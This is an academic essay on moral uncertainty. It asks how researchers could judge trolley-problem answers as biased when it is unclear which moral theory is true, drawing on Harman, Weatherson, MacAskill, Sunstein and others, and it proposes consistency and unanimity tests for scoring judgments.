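Harman objects that uncertaintism, the view that our moral credences determine what we should do, implies that certainty in a false moral theory is an excuse. On this view, someone who is certain of a false theory should do whatever it requires, and we cannot blame a person for doing what she should have done in light of everything she believed. Harman thinks such certainty is no excuse. She describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people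 to protect the family's finances. Max knows that he is killing innocent people, and in her view that is enough to make him blameworthy.

Factual mistakes are different from moral ones. Anne gives her dying husband a drink that she has every reason to think will cure him, but it poisons him. We don't blame Anne, but Harman argues that her ignorance of the poison fully explains why. The case gives no reason to think that a false belief about the morality of poisoning would also have excused her.

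On Harman's alternative, Actualism, what a person should do usually depends on her beliefs about the non-moral facts and on the moral theory that is actually true. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, because she might kill someone. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive. After listening to a conservative speaker, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. An Uncertaintist has to tell Bob to break his promise if the wrong is grave enough on the speaker's view. Harman thinks that if he did, he would be mistreating his daughter because she is a woman, and that she could reasonably resent it.

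The participant on the footbridge is more like Bob than Barbara, because she knows that pushing would kill one person and save five, and is unsure only about which theory is true. According to Actualism, she should push if consequentialism is true, even if she has weighed the arguments carefully and has a credence of 0.9 in deontology. Replacing her actual credences with the ones she would be justified in having doesn't change this. Harman points out that if testimony can justify false moral beliefs, Max may be justified in holding his, but she still thinks he is to blame for the killings.

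These examples are persuasive partly because we are certain that the Mafia's code and the speaker's opinions are false. It is much harder to blame a careful reader of Kamm and Singer for siding with whichever of them is wrong. Someone who thinks credences matter could therefore claim only that they matter in disputes between reasonable theories, and MacAskill and colleagues note that their approach would still work with that limit. Harman would probably object that nobody is in a position to draw that limit, since moral truths that are obvious to some people are hard for others to see, even when they try.

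Brian Weatherson defends a similar view, which he calls normative externalism. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), he argues that people should live up to the correct principles, which may not be their own. Field (2020), in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes his remark that we should conform to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own".

In a review of *Normative Externalism*, Russell (2020) describes the book's version of the footbridge case, which has very low stakes. Pranksters will play a prank on Vicky and 100 other people unless Zania plays it on Vicky. Weatherson answers that Zania should do it if consequentialism is true and should not if deontology is true, and that there is nothing more to say.

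Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, had already argued that there is no such wrong as moral recklessness. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure, but not certain, that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener rather than arsenic. Using it would be seriously wrong. In another, Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is fairly sure, but not certain, that it is permissible. Weatherson thinks the mere probability that eating meat is wrong should not change what she does, though many people think that she too should play it safe.

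Weatherson also finds a logical problem in the simplest principle of moral caution, which is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle and almost sure that she may eat the steak. From the principle and her slight doubt, she can deduce that eating the steak is wrong. She should then be certain that it is wrong, so she cannot coherently remain almost sure that it is permissible. Weatherson finds this absurd because he thinks people can be uncertain about such a hard question without being incoherent.

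The problem disappears if "wrong" has a different sense in the two places. MacAskill and colleagues have an independent reason to distinguish two senses of "ought". In their example, Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters, and she ought to take the option that is slightly wrong on both views she considers. She doesn't revise her credence in either view when she reaches that conclusion, but she would have to if "ought" meant the same thing throughout. In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) similarly accepts one sense of "should" that depends on which theory is true and another that depends on how probable each theory is.

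Weatherson also objects that anyone who took care to avoid moral recklessness would be a "moral fetishist", someone who cares about rightness as such and not about the people affected. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. Someone who sees that she has been wrong about an issue should start to care about new things, and it is hard to see why she would if she had no concern for doing right. The participant on the footbridge may hesitate because she cares about both the man and the five and doesn't know how to weigh them.

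### What each side can call a bias

Russell complains that normative externalism gives Zania no guidance. He compares it to a scene in Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, in which an old man advises the hero always to do the right thing. The advice doesn't help the hero decide whether to turn a mob's anger on a pizzeria or let the mob attack its owner. Weatherson denies that his view fails to guide people, though Russell finds this hard to reconcile with what Weatherson says about Zania. Whoever is right, an experimenter who wants to score answers needs a standard she can apply, and she doesn't know the true theory any more than the participants do.

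Externalism therefore does little to help a psychologist who wants to keep the label "omission bias". If consequentialism is true, people who refuse to push depart systematically from the truth, and an externalist can call that a bias even if they reasoned well. But the psychologist can't reasonably be more confident that the label fits than that consequentialism is true.

A credence-weighted standard supports a charge of unreasonableness instead. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "bias", since we don't usually call people biased for following good but misleading evidence. MacAskill and colleagues think we can make both kinds of appraisal. For example, we can praise someone deceived by an evil demon for the way she forms her beliefs and still say she is doing very badly at finding the truth.

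Weatherson poses a dilemma for anyone who judges people by the principles it is rational for them to accept. As Russell explains it, the standard could be what a person thinks her evidence supports. Antoine, who concludes that he should kill a prankster to prevent a larger number of pranks, would then pass if his beliefs fit together. The standard could instead be what the evidence really supports, but then it is external to Antoine after all.

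When scoring judgments, we can accept the second option. A participant who is certain of deontology because she has never heard an argument against it should not pass just because her answer fits her certainty. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that any rule for handling moral doubt applies even to people who reject the rule, including the rule that people should handle doubt however they see fit. A credence-weighted standard is external in the limited sense that it holds people to what the available arguments support, which they could in principle find out. It doesn't require them to have found the true theory.

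### Are the intuitions evidence?

Much of the support for deontology comes from intuitions about cases like the footbridge, which psychologists suspect of bias. If credences should follow the evidence, our credence in deontology will depend on these intuitions. It seems circular to then use that credence to argue that the intuitions are not biased.

Philosophers disagree sharply about how much moral intuitions are worth. In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) place Peter Singer at one extreme because he regards these intuitions as biases without rational justification. They place Frances Kamm at the other because she thinks a moral theory can hardly be acceptable unless it agrees with our intuitions.

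In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer offers an evolutionary explanation of our reactions to the trolley cases. Our ancestors lived in small groups where people could hurt each other only at close range, so we inherited a strong aversion to that kind of violence. Nobody could kill by pulling a railway switch until recently, so we have no such aversion to that. Singer thinks it cannot matter morally how long a method of killing has been available, and concludes that we should not trust our reaction to the push.

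The psychologist Joshua Greene argued in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) that judgments typical of deontology come from emotional reactions, and that deontological philosophers find reasons for them afterwards. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compared such reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar conditions. He compares conscious reasoning to the manual mode, recommends it for unfamiliar moral problems, and thinks it tends to favour consequentialism.

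Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans add no support to these arguments. To discredit the reaction to the push, Singer and Greene need the premise that it responds to something morally irrelevant, such as closeness or physical force. No scan can show that closeness is irrelevant, so they have to rely on a moral intuition of their own. Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise but says almost nobody would dispute his. That is a good answer for physical force, but a much weaker one for the difference between harming someone as a means and harming him as a side effect, because many deontologists think this difference matters.

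In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane points out that evolution also shaped the convictions utilitarians rely on, such as the belief that pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it is hard to see why only deontological beliefs would be affected. MacAskill and colleagues suggest more recent sources of bias on both sides. People who want to quantify everything may be prejudiced against the subtler parts of morality, while those who find numbers cold may be prejudiced against theories that use them.

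### Horowitz and Kamm on gains and losses

Tamara Horowitz made a more specific argument in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998). She used prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between risky options.

Their best-known experiment concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group had the same options, but the researchers described the certain one as 400 people dying, and 78% chose the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky argue that the first wording leads people to start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while the second leads them to start from 600 survivors and see each death as a loss. People take more risks to avoid losses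 than to obtain gains.

Horowitz applied this to Warren Quinn's rescuers, who can save five people only by driving over a man trapped on the road. The man will live if they leave him alone, so his death looks like a loss. The five are about to die, so their survival looks like a gain. If people mind losses more than they value equal gains, they may refuse to drive over him even if killing is no worse than letting die.

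Kamm answered her in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998). Kamm holds that the two distinctions do not always coincide. In her case of the driver fetching anti-venom, for example, death would be a loss for all six people. In *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (2018), Colombo accepts this but rejects Kamm's further claim that the doing/allowing distinction is not open to the same framing effects.

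Colombo thinks Horowitz may have the explanation of the disease experiment backwards. When people read that 400 will die under a programme, choosing it may feel like doing harm. When they read that 200 will be saved, the other deaths may feel like harm they allow. People's reluctance to do harm would then explain their choices without a separate attitude to losses.

The published percentages fit both explanations. Kahneman and Tversky's has the advantage of also covering cases in which nobody does any harm. For example, people ask for more money to give up a healthy knee than to forgo getting back one they have already lost. But people could really have this attitude to losses without it explaining the intuition about Quinn's rescuers. Dreisbach argues in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory* that nobody has shown that prospect theory explains moral decisions better than its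 rivals do.

*Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) offers another reply, that Horowitz overlooks the role of reflection on our first reactions. People who defend the doing/allowing distinction also ask whether their reactions to cases fit principles they can accept. This makes deontology less dependent on any single intuition, though reflection can't help much if the same bias affects the principles too.

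Colombo (2024) proposes a compromise in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*. She thinks we classify behaviour as doing harm when it departs from the normal course of events, as when someone pushes a man into a pond. We classify it as allowing harm when it fits what we would normally expect, as when a jogger runs past a man who is already drowning. In ordinary cases, this classification is a fairly reliable guide to things that do matter, such as the person's intentions and how likely the harm was. But Colombo doesn't think the distinction matters in itself. If she is right, we would have these intuitions even if deontology were false, which reduces their value as evidence for it.

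### How much evidence of bias changes

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much is at stake. Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.4 in deontology before she considers any intuitions about cases, and that consequentialism is the only alternative. She then thinks about the footbridge and similar cases, and finds that pushing seems wrong. If she believes that people are three times as likely to have such intuitions if deontology is true, her new credence is

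(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67.

Now suppose she becomes convinced that a bias would produce these intuitions whichever theory was true. The intuitions are then equally likely on both theories, so the 3 in the formula becomes 1. Her credence falls back to 0.4, where it was before she considered the cases. It falls no further, because learning that the intuitions don't support a theory gives her no evidence against it.

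Whether this changes the verdict depends on the constraint weight, k. With five people on the track and the lower of the two scales for comparing the theories, she should refuse to push if her credence times k exceeds 4. If k is 8, the product falls from 5.3 to 3.2, so she should now push, and her refusal is now an error. If k is 20, it falls from 13.3 to 8, and she should still refuse. In this example, evidence of bias changes the verdict only if k is between 6 and 10.

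Few people will find a debunking argument completely convincing. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a bias makes the intuitions inevitable. If no bias does, she thinks the probability of having them is 0.9 if deontology is true and 0.3 if consequentialism is. The overall probabilities are then 0.95 and 0.65, and her credence in deontology is 0.49. If k is 8, her credence times k is 3.9, which is just low enough for her to push.

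Kahane's point can reverse the result. Perhaps her starting credence of 0.4 in deontology already reflected a conviction that it can't be wrong to bring about the better outcome. She took this conviction to be twice as likely if consequentialism is true as if deontology is. If she decides that it too comes from a bias, she should remove its effect as well. Her credence in deontology then rises to 0.57.

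| What she thinks of the evidence | Credence in deontology | With a k of 8 | With a k of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intuitions about cases are good evidence | 0.67 | Refuse | Refuse |
| There is an even chance that a bias produced them | 0.49 | Push | Refuse |
| A bias would produce them on either theory | 0.4 | Push | Refuse |
| The same is true of the conviction behind consequentialism | 0.57 | Refuse | Refuse |

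So evidence of bias can matter a good deal without settling whether refusing is an error. The calculation may also understate the effect of that evidence, because the constraint weight, k, often comes from intuitions too. Someone might have set k at 20 because pushing the man seemed so terrible. If she loses confidence in that feeling and lowers k to 8, while her credence falls to 0.4, the product of k and her credence drops from 13.3 to 3.2, and she should push.

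### Where else credences can come from

One source for the starting credence of 0.4 is theoretical argument. Quinn's argument about the ownership of our bodies, for example, does not depend on a judgment about the footbridge case. Colombo also quotes Woollard's argument that if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, then either we may kill to protect our personal projects or we must constantly make sacrifices to save strangers. A committed consequentialist will accept the sacrifices, but most people will find both options hard to believe.

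The other side also has theoretical arguments. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked how it can be rational to forbid one killing when it would prevent several others that are just as bad. Arguments like his and Quinn's rely on intuitions at some point, but the intuitions are about general principles. A bias in our reactions to physical violence would not necessarily affect these intuitions.

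Another possible source of credences is what philosophers believe. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey collected answers from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Respondents could choose more than one. In the lever case, 63% said one should switch the trolley and 13% said one should not. In the footbridge case, 22% said one should push and 56% said one should not.

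These figures do not justify a credence of 0.32 in deontology, because they measure how many philosophers favour the view, not how confident they are. If 100 philosophers each had a credence of 0.51 in deontology, all of them might say they leaned towards it, yet none would think it much more likely than not. Philosophers' opinions are also not independent, since they read the same books and learn from one another. Ten people who reached a view separately would be much stronger evidence for it than ten students of one persuasive teacher.

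The charge of circularity also applies to the survey. Philosophers who reject pushing may do so because of the same intuition that psychologists find in their participants. If a bias produces that intuition, the philosophers' answers reflect the same bias and provide no independent evidence that pushing is wrong.

The figures also don't measure the credence we need for the footbridge case, which is the credence in a constraint that forbids this particular act, whatever theory it belongs to. More than half of the respondents were against pushing, though only about a third favoured deontology, so many philosophers apparently reject the push without being deontologists. The survey had no question about how many lives would override the constraint, so it provides no information about k.

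The survey does show that informed people disagree, which is a reason for modesty. MacAskill and colleagues compare moral disagreement to a case in which two people quickly add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals. Each should think the mistake is quite likely her own. They also cite research on overconfidence, in which people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

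That research concerned questions with known answers, and we can't check directly whether people are equally overconfident about ethics. But overconfidence could affect whether an intuition counts as an error. A researcher who is 98% sure of consequentialism, and gives the rest of her credence to deontology, should call refusing to push an error unless k is above 200. If she ought to be only 70% sure, refusing is appropriate whenever k is above about 13.

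None of these sources gives a precise number, which leaves room for abuse. Suppose that 70 out of 100 participants refuse to push and that k is 20. A researcher who puts the credence in deontology at 0.15 will count the 70 refusals as errors. If she puts it at 0.25, she will count the other 30 answers as errors instead. She could defend either figure, so if she chooses after seeing the results, she can reach whichever conclusion she prefers.

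She should therefore fix the credences, the constraint weight, the scale and the rule for combining theories before she scores any judgments. Psychologists register their predictions in advance for a similar reason. She should also not count her participants' refusals as evidence for the credence she uses to score those refusals. An examiner who marked the most common answer to each question as correct would never find the majority wrong. If her results give her a reason to revise the credences, for instance because the refusals depend on something that every plausible theory treats as irrelevant, she can use the revised credences in her next experiment.

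## Can a mixed standard be made to excuse any judgment?

A researcher who fixes the credences and the constraint weight in advance can't adjust them to suit her results, but she can still choose values that make the standard excuse whatever judgments she expects. A critic may therefore object that a mixed standard is too flexible to count as a standard.

### Any single answer can be defended

Suppose a man refuses to kill one person to save 1,000,001, giving up a net gain of a million lives. His refusal is appropriate only if his credence in deontology (p) times the weight of the constraint (k) exceeds a million. If p is only 0.1, a k of just over ten million is enough. Now suppose a woman pushes someone off the footbridge to save two people, a net gain of one life. Her choice is appropriate if pk is below 1, so with a k of 20 she needs a credence in deontology below 0.05. Both sets of values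 are coherent, and a committed utilitarian may well have a credence that low.

For any number of people on the track, a large enough pk justifies refusing to push and a small enough pk justifies pushing. The psychologists who assumed that only outcomes matter may have used the wrong standard, but at least that standard classified some answers as errors.

Adding theories to the standard makes it even easier to excuse a judgment. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which an act is wrong whenever most people would condemn it, and as bad as 50 deaths. Most people condemn the push, so this theory lowers its score by 5. Consequentialism, which has the other 0.9 of her credence, raises it by only 3.6. Refusing to push is therefore appropriate, even though she has no credence in deontology. If common opinion is given enough weight, the majority's judgment can never count as wrong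 by this standard, and "bias" comes to mean disagreeing with the majority.

### Absolute prohibitions

An absolute prohibition does not even need a substantial credence to justify refusing to push. If killing is infinitely wrong on some theory, pk is infinite whenever p is above zero, so refusing is always right and only the people who push are judged wrong. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a very improbable theory with enormous stakes determines the verdict.

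MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which gives lying a value of 9.99, and 0.01 in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If that theory gives lying a value of minus infinity, then the average value of lying, weighted by his credences, is also minus infinity, and Doug should let the ten people die.

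Jacob Ross suggested that we might either accept this conclusion or say that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such a theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. They think absolutism is false, but a credence of zero would mean that no evidence could make Doug reconsider, even if all his intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection. Even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident to them, because Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe were absolutists on some readings.

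They also point out that accepting the conclusion would not give Doug a usable answer. He should have some credence in the view that it is absolutely wrong not to save the ten. Both options then have some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so their averages are undefined. On the footbridge, a small credence in an absolute duty to rescue would have the same effect, and the standard that had excused every refusal could no longer be used to judge either refusing or pushing.

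Their main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. We can't be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, yet few of us think this tiny chance should decide whether we go to church. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, but they admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory one. This is a fair defence of averaging against the charge that it creates a special difficulty, but it is less helpful to a researcher who has to score the answers before anyone finds the solution.

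One suggestion is to represent absolutism as only ranking options, without specifying how much worse one is than another. We could then use the Borda rule, which counts how many alternatives each option beats. With only two options, a theory with a credence of 0.01 would lose to one with a credence of 0.99.

The other suggestion is to change the scale so that consequentialism and absolutism agree on how bad killing is, and consequentialism treats letting someone die as equally bad. Each death then has the overriding importance that absolutism reserves for killings, and pushing prevents a net four deaths. Pushing is appropriate as long as the credence in this version of consequentialism is more than a quarter of the credence in absolutism. If the credence in absolutism is 0.01, anything above 0.0025 is enough.

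This stops the prohibition from winning automatically. But two theories that together have little more than 1% of the person's credence now decide the case, and the rest matters only when there is a tie. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less plausible than the usual one, though they think Doug should give it some credence.

A simpler remedy is to ignore any theory whose credence falls below some threshold. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for a similar threshold that absolutists might use when unsure of the facts. In their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two skiers head down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you ought to kill a murderer to save his victims, but that it is absolutely wrong to kill someone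 unaware of the danger he poses.

Suppose you may shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1, and each skier has a 0.08 chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is just over 0.15, so you may not shoot both. If we avoid this result by judging each shot separately, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

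Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answer that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. Michael Huemer objects that we would then have to prefer exposing a crowd to risks just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if someone in the crowd was almost certain to be harmed.

A threshold for moral theories has the same weakness. If we ignore every theory with a credence below 0.05, we will ignore ten absolutist theories with a credence of 0.01 each, but we will consider one absolutist theory with a credence of 0.1. The verdict then depends on how finely we divide the theories.

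The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, which gives the prohibition a finite weight but caps the value of saving lives. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, while the value of saving lives grows more and more slowly and never exceeds 100. Someone certain of this theory would never knowingly kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. But if she has a credence of 0.01 in it and 0.99 in ordinary consequentialism, the prohibition carries about as much weight as ten lives, and she should push one person to his death to save a dozen.

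This seems the best of the remedies, because it keeps the absolutist's verdicts without letting a tiny credence in absolutism settle every case. But it requires each extra life to count for less, and it is odd to think that saving a third person matters less because we have already saved two others.

### A parallel dispute about consequentialism

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether consequentialism excludes anything. To consequentialise a moral theory is to restate it as a form of consequentialism by ranking outcomes so that the ranking matches its verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory on which right acts are those that accord with God's will, and God wills that we keep the Ten Commandments. We can restate it by ranking outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which she breaks one.

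Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that for any plausible moral theory, we can rank outcomes so that the acts the theory calls right are the ones with the best outcomes. James Dreier defends the same claim. If they are right, saying that the right act is the one with the best outcome may tell us very little, because we can always adjust "best" to fit.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that some moral theories can't be put in consequentialist form. He defines consequentialism broadly, but requires a single ranking of outcomes to give the right answer in every choice anyone might face. He proves that a theory meets this requirement exactly when it satisfies three conditions. First, the same outcomes must be right whoever is choosing. Second, every choice must include at least one right option. Third, if one outcome is right and another is wrong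 in some choice, the second can't be right in any other choice where the first is available.

A theory of rights can break the condition about who is choosing. Suppose that in one outcome you violate somebody's rights and I violate nobody's, and in the other the reverse is true. If each of us must avoid violating rights ourselves, I should choose the first outcome and you should choose the second. Portmore and others allow a separate ranking for each agent, but Brown thinks this abandons the idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximise. Dreier answers that theories on which every option is sometimes wrong are not plausible. His claim covers only plausible theories, so it excludes some of the theories that don't fit.

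To illustrate reversals, Brown uses a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best option. If the options contain 80, 100 and 120 units of well-being, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If they contain 60, 80 and 100, both 80 and 100 are right. If only the best options are right, no single ranking can produce both results.

Either choice is easy to consequentialise by itself, since we can put the permitted options at the top of the ranking. The conflict appears only when we require one ranking to cover both. Similarly, we can fit a mixed standard to any single answer by choosing a value of pk, but that value may not fit the same person's answer to the next question.

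### What has to stay the same from case to case

Choices in these dilemmas depend only on the product pk, so we can't work out a participant's credence from them. But we can find certain errors without knowing the credence, because pk, whatever its value, should be the same in cases that differ only in the number of people in danger.

Suppose a participant refuses to push when pushing would save five people. Refusing gives up a net gain of four lives, so pk must be above 4. If she agrees to push in an otherwise identical case where pushing would save only three, pk must be below 2. No combination of credence and constraint weight fits both answers. The opposite pattern, pushing for five and refusing for three, is consistent and implies that pk is between 2 and 4.

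More cases make the test stricter. Six versions with different numbers of people in danger allow 64 combinations of answers. Only seven of these fit some value of pk, because a participant must push in all six, refuse in all six, or refuse up to some number and push above it. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would have about an 11% chance of producing one of the seven.

This test avoids the dispute about how to put the theories on one scale. If consequentialism raises the badness of letting die, the value of pk at which someone should start to push is no longer a simple guide, but extra people on the track still strengthen the case for pushing under both theories. The same holds for My Favorite Theory and variance voting. A person who settles her uncertainty by lottery might sometimes refuse to push to save five and push to save three, but she should not do so more often than she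 pushes for five and refuses for three.

A similar test compares two kinds of case. Suppose a participant thinks that, to save five people, it is right to push the man but wrong to pull the lever. Her judgment about pushing implies that the constraint counts for less than four lives, while her judgment about the lever implies that it counts for more. Both acts kill one person, but pushing the man also uses him as a means. No standard deontological theory makes the constraint stronger for the lever than for the push, so no mixture of these theories with consequentialism can either.

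Many deontologists would allow her to leave the lever alone, so her mistake is to judge that pulling it is wrong. We could support both her judgments by inventing a code of honour that permits killing by hand and forbids killing by machine. But this shows only that the test depends on which theories we allow.

Consistency is a weak requirement. The man who would let more than a million people die rather than push is consistent if he also refuses to push when fewer are in danger, and the woman who pushes to save two is consistent if she also pushes whenever more are in danger. Anyone who scores judgments against a mixed standard has to restrict the standard's settings to say that either of them is wrong.

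### Four restrictions on the auditor

The auditor needs a closed list of theories. A reasonable condition for including a theory is that there are arguments for it other than the answers she is about to score. This condition excludes the code of honour and the theory that an act is wrong whenever most people condemn it. It need not exclude common-sense morality, if someone has organised it into general duties that could conflict with some common answers.

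The drawback is that the true theory may not be on the list. Someone whose religious tradition is missing could reasonably reject the results, and so could a virtue ethicist, since more philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey leaned towards virtue ethics than towards either consequentialism or deontology. Some theories are also hard to include even if the auditor wants to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can use Kantian ethics to judge whether an act violates the moral law, but not to conclude that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

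Leaving a theory out also gives it zero credence, which MacAskill and colleagues thought unreasonable in the case of absolutism. The auditor can partly avoid this by reserving some credence for theories she has not listed. If she reserves 0.05 and assumes that no theory puts more than 40 lives' worth of weight on the choice, the missing theories can change the score by at most two lives. She can then report only the verdicts that such a change would not reverse.

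She also has to fix the credences in advance. But any exact figure will look arbitrary, and a participant could fairly ask why she should be judged by someone else's credences. Externalists such as Harman and Weatherson would reject the whole exercise.

A range is easier to defend than an exact figure. Suppose the auditor allows any credence in deontology from 0.2 to 0.5 and any k from 10 to 40. The product pk lies between 2 and 20. Refusing to push is an error on every setting only if at least 22 people are in danger, and pushing is an error on every setting only if it saves just two. The standard footbridge case, with five people on the track, falls between these limits, so the auditor can't call either answer an error. Psychologists who have relied on that case may find this hard to accept, but a narrower range would need an argument that nobody has yet given.

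Preventing fanaticism requires bounded weights. If k can't exceed 1,000 and p, the credence in deontology, can't exceed 0.5, then pk is at most 500, and refusing to kill one person to save a million is always an error. Most moderate deontologists would accept that verdict. An absolutist would correctly object that the auditor has assumed her view is false.

It is unclear how many people this excludes. According to Tarsney, Aboodi and colleagues claim that hardly any secular deontologist today is an absolutist, but Huemer has compiled a credible list of recent exceptions. Many religious participants may be absolutists too. The auditor could score absolutists separately by checking whether they follow the prohibition they profess. Even moderate deontologists could object that a limit of 1,000 is no better justified than 500 or 5,000, but the exact limit matters little if the experiment never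 puts more than a few dozen people in danger.

Finally, the auditor should look for patterns across answers, since one inconsistent pair may be only a slip. This requires more questions, and participants who notice the pattern may adjust their later answers to look consistent.

Giving each question to a separate group avoids that problem. Suppose 60% of one group refuse to push when five people are in danger, and 45% of a similar group refuse when three are. If the difference is not due to chance, at least 15% of people would refuse for five and push for three. The auditor can't tell which people they are, because nobody answered both questions.

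Moral particularists, who think that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, could reject the assumption that pk stays the same. They would still need to identify a relevant difference between saving three people and saving five that makes the smaller rescue easier to justify. In Brown's example of a theory that accepts 80% of the best outcome, adding or removing an option can change which of the others are permissible, so the auditor should also offer the same kinds of option in every case she compares.

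## Which judgments fail under every theory with credence?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, claims that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. He thinks people rely on simple moral rules that usually work well but sometimes misfire. Psychologists can show that a rule about facts has misfired by checking the facts or the logic. For example, people who think that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller have made an elementary mistake about probability. Moral judgments cannot be checked in this way, and a deontologist who learns that her judgment lowers total welfare need not think it mistaken. Sunstein therefore looked for errors that people with very different moral theories could all recognise.

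In one of Sunstein's examples, two companies each have ten million customers. Company A knows that its product will kill ten of them. Company B knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Sunstein predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish Company A more severely. But a one-in-a-million risk to ten million people means about ten deaths, so the two companies have done the same thing. It is hard to think of a moral theory that would treat them differently.

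His other examples are less convincing. He illustrates a misplaced fear of betrayal with a study in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars. Drivers of one had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of the other had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. Over two-thirds chose the more dangerous car. Koehler and Gershoff replied to Sunstein that a safety device that kills its owner also damages people's trust in manufacturers and regulators, so it may be reasonable to accept some extra risk to avoid it. Nearly doubling one's risk of death seems a lot of extra risk to accept, but even a consequentialist could count the damage to trust.

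For most of his cases, Sunstein relied on what he called weak consequentialism, the view that consequences matter, other things being equal. Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, objected that this view is too weak to prove an error. Someone can agree that consequences matter and still think that the duty not to kill matters more. Sunstein also claimed that pushing the man off the footbridge does not differ in principle from diverting the trolley, but many deontologists deny this.

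Barbara Fried asked how we can tell a rule of thumb from a principle someone holds for its own sake. People will spend millions to rescue a child from a well but refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. They may have misapplied a rule about saving lives, or they may think it wrong to stand by while a particular person dies. *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) makes a related distinction between mental shortcuts and moral rules that people deliberately maintain, even if the rules began as automatic emotional reactions.

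Other critics disagreed about whether Sunstein needed common ground. *Do normative standards advance our understanding of moral judgment?* (2005) questions the value of a normative framework for studying moral judgment and proposes subjective rationality as the standard instead. Jonathan Baron thought Sunstein was too cautious, arguing that widespread disagreement with utilitarianism does not show that its arguments fail.

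Sunstein was right that we can identify some errors without a contentious theory, but there are fewer of them than he thought. The example of the two companies suggests how to find them.

### The unanimity test

Suppose that people are more likely to condemn pulling the lever when they hear it described in a Scottish accent than in an English one. Neither consequentialism nor deontology implies that the accent matters. We can call this the unanimity test. If a factor systematically changes people's judgments, and no theory on the auditor's list treats that factor as morally relevant, its influence is a bias whatever credences the auditor assigns to those theories.

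If the auditor uses expected choiceworthiness, a change of accent that leaves an option's score the same on every theory also leaves the weighted sum the same, whether the credence in deontology is 0.01 or 0.99. The correct judgment is therefore the same in both accents, and anyone who gives different answers is wrong at least once. As with the consistency test on pk, the auditor does not need to know the participant's credences.

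The test cannot show which of the two answers is wrong. It also depends on which theories the auditor lists, so a factor that looks irrelevant may matter under a theory left off the list. Researchers can rarely change one factor alone, because a different description may lead people to imagine a different case.

### Wording

McDonald and colleagues (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of valence framing effects, in which people's judgments depend on whether a description emphasises an option's good or bad outcomes. In the best-known example, Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, most people's choice depended on whether the researchers described the same programme by its survivors or its deaths.

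No plausible moral theory treats wording as morally relevant in itself. Colombo suggests that describing the programme in terms of deaths makes it feel like doing harm. This may explain people's answers, but it does not justify them. The disease will kill all 600 people unless someone acts, so on either description the programme fails to save 400 of them, and anyone who thinks it kills them has misunderstood the case.

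A better defence is that wording can convey a recommendation. An official who announces that a programme will save 200 people probably approves of it, and it may be sensible to take that into account. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating in both versions how many people will live and how many will die. The last words people read may still influence them, but it is much harder to argue that they learned anything relevant from those words.

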